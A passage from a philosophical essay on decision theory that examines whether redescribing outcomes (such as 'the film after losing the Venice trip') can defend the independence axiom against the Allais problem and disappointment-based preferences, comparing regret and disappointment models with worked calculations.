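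Mamou objects by describing Mauricette, who has the same circular preferences as Maurice for different reasons. She prefers the mountains to staying at home because she loves skiing, and she loves Rome even more. But going to Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. She seems as reasonable as Maurice, yet she has no reason to prefer staying at home to the mountains, even when she imagines having turned down Rome. Dreier could answer that she has split the wrong outcome and should split Rome instead, putting Rome without homesickness at the top of her ranking and Rome with homesickness at the bottom.

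Filipović's objection is more serious. Herb can also pass Dreier's test, because he may well prefer "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" to Volkswagen. Adding imaginary preferences to his real ones does not make them less arbitrary.

Philip Pettit argued in 1991 that people want outcomes for their properties. In Mamou's illustration, John is drawn to going to the cinema but also put off by it, because going would disappoint his mother. On Pettit's view, decision theory takes attitudes to outcomes as given and cannot determine which outcomes are the same without relying on the everyday psychology of what people want. The Venice example fits this view easily, since one showing of the film would remind the agent of what she has lost, and she wants to avoid that property. But Herb wants to avoid the property of being Fiat when Volkswagen is available, so appealing to desired properties does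 not exclude his preferences either. Mamou also finds Pettit's reliance on everyday psychology poorly supported.

Mamou's own defence of moderate Humeanism starts from Savage's requirement that descriptions of the world "leave no relevant aspect undescribed". A decision problem should therefore already include everything the agent cares about, so she cannot excuse an inconsistency by inventing a new distinction afterwards. Mamou leaves the question of which descriptions are legitimate to a separate theory. On this view, the Venice example has an incomplete list of outcomes and does not violate independence.

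Filipović replies that Herb would also include his strange distinctions from the start. The agent's interests determine both what the outcomes are and how she ranks them, so the two will rarely conflict. This makes the theory very permissive, although an agent can still violate it. Someone who honestly said that losing the trip would make no difference to her evening, and still chose lottery 2, would be inconsistent by her own description.

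### Keeping the outcomes coarse

Faria (2016), in *Time, Hope, and Independence*, considers Broome's version of redescription the most defensible, but argues that some things that matter to people do not belong in an outcome. On this view, certainty and hope belong to an option as a whole because they depend on all its possible outcomes together. Faria would rather represent them explicitly in a richer theory than hide them in a long list of outcomes. The argument is stronger for hope than for disappointment. An agent hopes for the trip before the draw, whatever happens later, but she feels disappointed only if she loses, so her disappointment can easily be included in that outcome.

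Filipović rejects finer description altogether. If the agent's interests determine which differences can distinguish outcomes, nearly any difference will count. If something else determines this, as in Broome's theory, decision theory depends on a further theory about what people may reasonably care about. What they may reasonably care about will also vary with the setting, since what counts as cowardly, for example, depends partly on culture. Filipović prefers to keep the coarse outcomes and accept that requirements such as transitivity hold only in some domains.

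Restricting independence in this way would let it apply to an investor's choices but not to a choice between lotteries for a holiday. The agent could then keep her preference, and "the film" could remain a single outcome. But someone would still have to decide where the axiom applies. The obvious reason for exempting the Venice example is that disappointment makes the film worse, which is also the reason for calling disappointment a justifier.

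## How each view copes with disappointment in detail

Both views rely on disappointment making the film worse, but that fact is hard to fit into a formal theory on either view. The first problem for redescription is that some lotteries over its new outcomes cannot exist.

### Impossible lotteries

The axioms of expected utility theory apply to every lottery over the listed outcomes, and completeness requires the agent to rank any two of these lotteries. If "film after losing the trip" is a listed outcome, she must rank the lottery that gives it with probability 1. But in that lottery she never had a chance of the trip, so she cannot have lost it.

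The same problem affects the utilities. The earlier redescription assigned a utility of 100 to the trip, 0 to an ordinary evening at home, and −20 to watching the film after losing the trip. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's method, this means she is indifferent between an ordinary evening at home and a lottery with a one in six chance of the trip and a five in six chance of watching the film after losing the trip. But someone who misses a one in six chance has not lost a trip she was almost certain to get, so the lottery that is supposed to define the utility of that outcome cannot produce it.

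*Why MEU?*, a textbook chapter on maximising expected utility, illustrates the difficulty with Machina's mother and her treat. If she cares about fairness, the outcome "the daughter simply gets the treat" includes the fact that chance did not decide it, and the same is true for the son. A lottery between these two outcomes is then contradictory, because chance would decide something that chance did not decide. The chapter calls this a genuine drawback of redescription, because it removes a popular way of defining utility and a popular argument for maximising it.

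Faria finds the same difficulty in Savage's theory. Savage's proof assumes that the agent can rank every way of assigning outcomes to states of the world, however arbitrary. One such assignment gives her the outcome "the film after losing the trip" in every state, including those where she wins the trip. Broome concedes that an option of this kind "seems causally impossible" and may have no place in anyone's preferences. He replies that the expected utility formula doesn't imply the assumption, so the formula could be right even if the assumption is false. He also expects that the proof could work without the assumption, though Faria notes that he doesn't show how.

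Broome's reply works fairly well for the Venice example, because the agent does face a choice between the redescribed outcomes when each is certain. After she loses the trip, she chooses between the film and an evening at home. That choice shows which she ranks higher, and this ranking, together with independence, is enough to imply that she should choose lottery 2. The impossible lotteries matter for assigning exact utilities to the outcomes, but not for defending her choice of lottery 2.

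Some theories avoid lotteries altogether. *Why MEU?* describes one that Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey developed in the 1960s, in which the agent ranks propositions. "Either I watch the film after losing the trip or I spend an ordinary evening at home" is a consistent proposition, although no lottery offers both. But such rankings are further removed from any choice the agent could make. Bradley and Stefánsson extend Jeffrey's theory with propositions about what would otherwise have happened. They show that the common choices in the Allais problem then maximise desirability, though not expected utility.

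### Properties of a whole lottery

Faria's point that certainty belongs to a whole option also matters for the sure-thing principle, Savage's counterpart of independence. Under this principle, a preference between two acts doesn't depend on the events in which they give the same outcome, so the agent is supposed to be able to judge states one at a time. But if a defender explains the Allais choices by redescribing "$1 million" as "$1 million for certain" in every state, the agent has to compare all the states to see that the million is certain.

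Broome answers that these comparisons affect people through their feelings, which they have in particular states. He had more difficulty with fairness, because it need not be a feeling. He argued that an outcome can include facts about what might have happened. For example, a ship that rots on the seabed without ever burning was still inflammable. According to Faria, he later accepted that fairness in such cases should not be included in the outcomes.

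*Why MEU?* offers a way to distinguish feelings from other concerns. Suppose the Allais draw takes place after the agent's death, and the money goes to her children, who never learn how they got it. Nobody will feel frustrated, but she might still prefer the predictable option. Now suppose the agent in the Venice example is choosing a fallback for a friend who will never hear about the draw. She has no reason to deny the friend the film. Her own preference depends on a feeling she has only if she loses, so Broome's answer covers it.

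Faria also argues that redescription hides information. From the fact that the agent dislikes the film after losing a 99.9% chance of the trip, we cannot infer how she would feel after losing a 50% chance, because that counts as a different outcome. A theory of disappointment should be able to predict the second reaction from the first.

### The Allais problem and three objections

Baccelli and Mongin test redescription by asking what happens when such a theory replaces the labels. One of their three main cases is the Allais problem. In *The Allais paradox*, Mongin argues that Allais meant the problem as an argument about how a rational person would choose, although economists later treated it as evidence against a theory of actual behaviour.

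In Baccelli and Mongin's version, someone draws one of 100 numbered balls from an urn. The prizes are in millions of francs:

| Option | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Q1 | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| P2 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Q2 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Allais's agent chooses P1 over Q1, and Q2 over P2. On balls 12–100, the two options in each pair give the same prize, so under the sure-thing principle, she should ignore those balls. The pairs are then identical, and she should choose either P1 and P2 or Q1 and Q2.

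The redescription in terms of regret, discussed earlier, makes ball 11 "nothing, with regret" under Q1 and "nothing, without regret" under Q2. Baccelli and Mongin have three objections:

- The redescription is incomplete. An agent prone to regret would also regret choosing P1 if she drew one of balls 1–10 and missed 500 million. Once every regret is included, her choice depends on how they balance.
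- It saves the principle trivially. The relabelled pairs no longer match, so the principle does not apply to them. Baccelli and Mongin want it to require Allais's choices, not just to stop forbidding them.
- It ignores existing work. Economists have developed detailed theories of regret and disappointment, and a defender should check whether these give the result that the labels promise.

In the Venice example, independence still constrains the agent's choice after the outcomes are redescribed, so the charge of triviality is only partly right. If she would rather stay at home than watch the film after losing the trip, the axiom requires her to choose lottery 2. But it takes her ranking of those two evenings as given.

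### Regret and disappointment in the Allais problem

Regret theories compare each prize with what the other option would have paid on the same ball. One simple rule, minimax regret, picks the option whose greatest possible regret is smallest. With P1 the greatest regret is getting 100 million instead of 500 million, and with Q1 it is getting nothing instead of 100 million. If the agent would regret the second more, she chooses P1. But P2 and Q2 involve the same regrets, so she also chooses P2. The rule obeys the sure-thing principle and does not produce Allais's choices.

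Baccelli and Mongin say that more sophisticated theories fail in the same way if they compare prizes ball by ball. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden's 1982 regret theory is an exception. It can produce Allais's choices, but only by assuming that a separate draw settles each option.

Disappointment theories compare a prize with the other prizes that the same option might have given. David Bell's *Disappointment in Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (1985) observes that someone who wins $10,000 as the top prize in a lottery may be much happier than someone who gets $10,000 as the lowest prize. Baccelli and Mongin use a later version of Bell's model, in which the value of a prize x is:

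u(x) − d(mean − x)

Here u is the ordinary utility of the money, and d is a disappointment function that increases as the prize falls further below the option's mean payout. The mean is 139 million for Q1 and 50 million for Q2, so winning nothing is more disappointing under Q1.

Baccelli and Mongin conclude that a very prudent agent, who looks only at the worst result of each option, will choose P1 and Q2. They are right about P1, but such an agent would choose P2 over Q2, because the mean of P2 is only 11 million and winning nothing is therefore less disappointing under P2 than under Q2.

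The model can still produce Allais's choices if the agent averages over all the balls. Suppose she values money at its face value and subtracts 1.1 times the average shortfall:

- P1: 100 − 1.1 × 0 = 100
- Q1: 139 − 1.1 × 36.1 = 99.29
- P2: 11 − 1.1 × 9.79 = 0.23
- Q2: 50 − 1.1 × 45 = 0.50

Under the disappointment theory, she now chooses P1 and Q2, but she violates the sure-thing principle, because the prize on balls 12–100 changes the mean and so changes how she feels about ball 11. The regret theories that compare ball by ball satisfy the principle but don't predict these choices, so Baccelli and Mongin's dilemma remains after the correction.

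### Whether the principle holds for richer outcomes

A defender of redescription can reply that the agent violates the principle only if the outcomes are sums of money. In Bell's formula, "nothing, 139 million short" could instead count as a single outcome with its own utility. An option's value is then the probability-weighted sum of these utilities, which is its expected utility.

Schwarz defends this approach in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*. He denies that material goods are the correct outcomes by default, and that anyone who describes outcomes differently is "redescribing" them. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* similarly defines a final outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about.

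This reply answers the objection that the principle fails, but it brings back the objection that the principle is trivial. On balls 12–100, P1 gives "100 million, exactly the mean" and Q1 gives "100 million, 39 million short". The two options no longer have an outcome in common, so the principle does not require the agent to ignore anything.

Schwarz accepts that any behaviour can be made to fit expected utility theory in this sense. He thinks the two sides are mostly talking about different things. Economists want a theory that predicts what consumers will buy, while philosophers want a general account of how to pursue any goal. He therefore rejects Broome's limits on redescription. If someone irrationally prefers one outcome to another and pays to get it, Schwarz would criticise her desire but not her choice.

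We can still test the theory if we have other evidence about what people want. *Why MEU?* gives the example of the world chess tournament, where we can safely assume the players want to win. In the Venice example, the agent's account of why she would hate the film is such evidence. But most of the verdict on her choice then comes from that evidence, and independence adds only that she should act on her preference between the two evenings.

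### Disappointment measured by size

People who reject independence can use a theory of disappointment without splitting the film into two outcomes. But the standard theories do not explain the Venice preference. Take the original utilities of 100 for the trip, 10 for the film and 0 for home, and let disappointment equal the shortfall from the lottery's mean utility:

- Lottery 1 has a mean of 99.91. The film falls 89.91 short, which costs 0.001 × 89.91 ≈ 0.090 on average, leaving about 99.820.
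- Lottery 2 has a mean of 99.90. Staying home falls 99.90 short, which costs 0.001 × 99.90 ≈ 0.100 on average, leaving about 99.800.

Lottery 1 is now ahead by 0.020, twice its lead without disappointment. Making the agent more sensitive to disappointment widens the gap further, because staying home is the bigger disappointment.

Reversing the ranking requires a further penalty of about 20 for watching the film after losing the trip, which is twice the film's value on an ordinary evening. The penalty has to come from the film's subject. An equally good film about volcanoes would fall just as far short of the trip, but it would not remind the agent of Venice.

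Elation could also favour lottery 2, since winning the trip feels better when the alternative is worse. In this model, that happens only if the utility added by each point above the mean exceeds the utility lost for each point below it by more than one unit. Such an agent would give up the film to enjoy winning more, which is not the reason in the example.

Other theories use a different point of comparison, as Masatlioglu and Raymond (2016) explain in *A Behavioral Analysis of Stochastic Reference Dependence*. Bell's model and that of Loomes and Sugden (1986), in *Disappointment and Dynamic Consistency in Choice under Uncertainty*, compare an outcome with the lottery's expected utility. Gul (1991), in *A Theory of Disappointment Aversion*, uses the lottery's certainty equivalent, the sure outcome the agent finds as good as the lottery. Kőszegi and Rabin's (2007) model compares each outcome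 with every other outcome the lottery might have given.

None of these changes makes lottery 2 come out ahead. Gul's theory adds one parameter, beta, to expected utility. If beta is 1, outcomes below the certainty equivalent count double:

- Lottery 1: (99.9 + 0.02) / 1.001 ≈ 99.820
- Lottery 2: 99.9 / 1.001 ≈ 99.800

The weighted model described earlier favoured lottery 2 because it doubled only the film's weight. Gul's theory also doubles the weight of staying home.

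The certainty equivalent appears on both sides of Gul's definition, so the theory gives a lottery's value only as the solution to an equation. *An explicit representation for disappointment aversion and other betweenness preferences* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2020) gives a direct formula. *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* (Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory beyond money to outcomes of any kind. But this extension doesn't help with Machina's example if the theory still treats the film as simply better than staying home.

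### Theories that respect stochastic dominance

Lottery 1 stochastically dominates lottery 2, so any theory that satisfies dominance and treats the film as a single outcome better than staying home must rank lottery 1 higher. Most economists want their theories to satisfy dominance, so they accept limits on how strong disappointment can be.

In Bell's model, suppose the agent values a gamble at its mean minus k times the average shortfall below the mean. Improving a prize above the mean also raises the mean, which makes every outcome below it more disappointing. The improvement always outweighs the extra disappointment if k is at most 1, but may not if k is larger. For example, if k is 2, the trip is worth 100 and staying home is worth 0, then a 1% chance of the trip and a 99% chance of staying home is worth 1 − 2 × 0.99 = −0.98, less than staying home for certain.

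The multiplier of 1.1 used for the Allais problem is therefore too high. But if 500 million francs is worth only 1.2 times as much to the agent as 100 million, a multiplier of 0.6 on shortfalls in utility gives the same choices without violating dominance.

| Theory | When it respects dominance |
|---|---|
| Bell; Loomes and Sugden, with disappointment proportional to the shortfall | If k is between 0 and 1 |
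| Gul | Always, for an agent averse to disappointment |
| Kőszegi and Rabin | If losses count between 0 and 2 times as much as gains |

Masatlioglu and Raymond prove the condition for the version of Kőszegi and Rabin's model where feelings are proportional to gains and losses. Nalpas gives a theoretical basis for Loomes and Sugden's approach and avoids conflicts with dominance by restricting how disappointment can change probability weights. When disappointment is too strong in these models, the agent turns down small chances of good things. This is a different failure from the Venice preference, and it gives her no reason to give up the film.

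Machina's 1982 theory allows a wider variety of preferences. It requires only that preferences change smoothly with the probabilities, so around any lottery the agent behaves approximately as if she had an ordinary utility function. She respects dominance if all these local utility functions rank the outcomes in the same order. The agent in the Venice example fails this condition, because she ranks the film above staying home when there is no chance of the trip and below staying home when the trip is almost certain.

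Honda and Sun (2024), in *Non-Allais Paradox and Context-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, let the utility function depend on the chance of a disappointing outcome. Their model gives the worst prize the same utility in every context and does not let any other prize fall below it. The chance of disappointment is 0.1% in both Venice lotteries and 100% when the agent chooses directly between the film and staying home, so the film's utility could differ between the two cases. But if staying home is the worst prize, the film's utility can never fall below that of staying home.

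Honda and Sun also review evidence about actual choices. In an experiment by Dembo and colleagues (2025), violations of dominance and of consistent ordering outweighed violations of independence for the vast majority of subjects. This makes dominance less reliable as a description of behaviour, but the violations may be mistakes. In another experiment they cite, subjects were strongly averse to receiving nothing, whereas the agent in the Venice example would rather receive nothing than a film.

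A theory can produce her preference without splitting the film if it lets the value of an outcome depend on which other outcome was possible. Masatlioglu and Raymond describe a general form of this kind, called quadratic utility, which assigns a value to every pair of outcomes and averages over the pairs. Give the pair "trip and trip" a value of 100, "film and film" 10 and "home and home" 0, so that the certain outcomes keep their original utilities. Then give "trip and home" a value of 50, halfway between its members, but give "trip and film" only 40 instead of 55:

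- Lottery 1: 0.999² × 100 + 2 × 0.999 × 0.001 × 40 + 0.001² × 10 ≈ 99.88
- Lottery 2: 0.999² × 100 + 2 × 0.999 × 0.001 × 50 + 0.001² × 0 ≈ 99.90

Lottery 2 now has the higher value, although the agent still prefers the film to staying home when each is certain. The low value for "trip and film" represents how bad it is to watch the film when she might have had the trip. Redescription includes the same information in the outcome "film after losing the trip".
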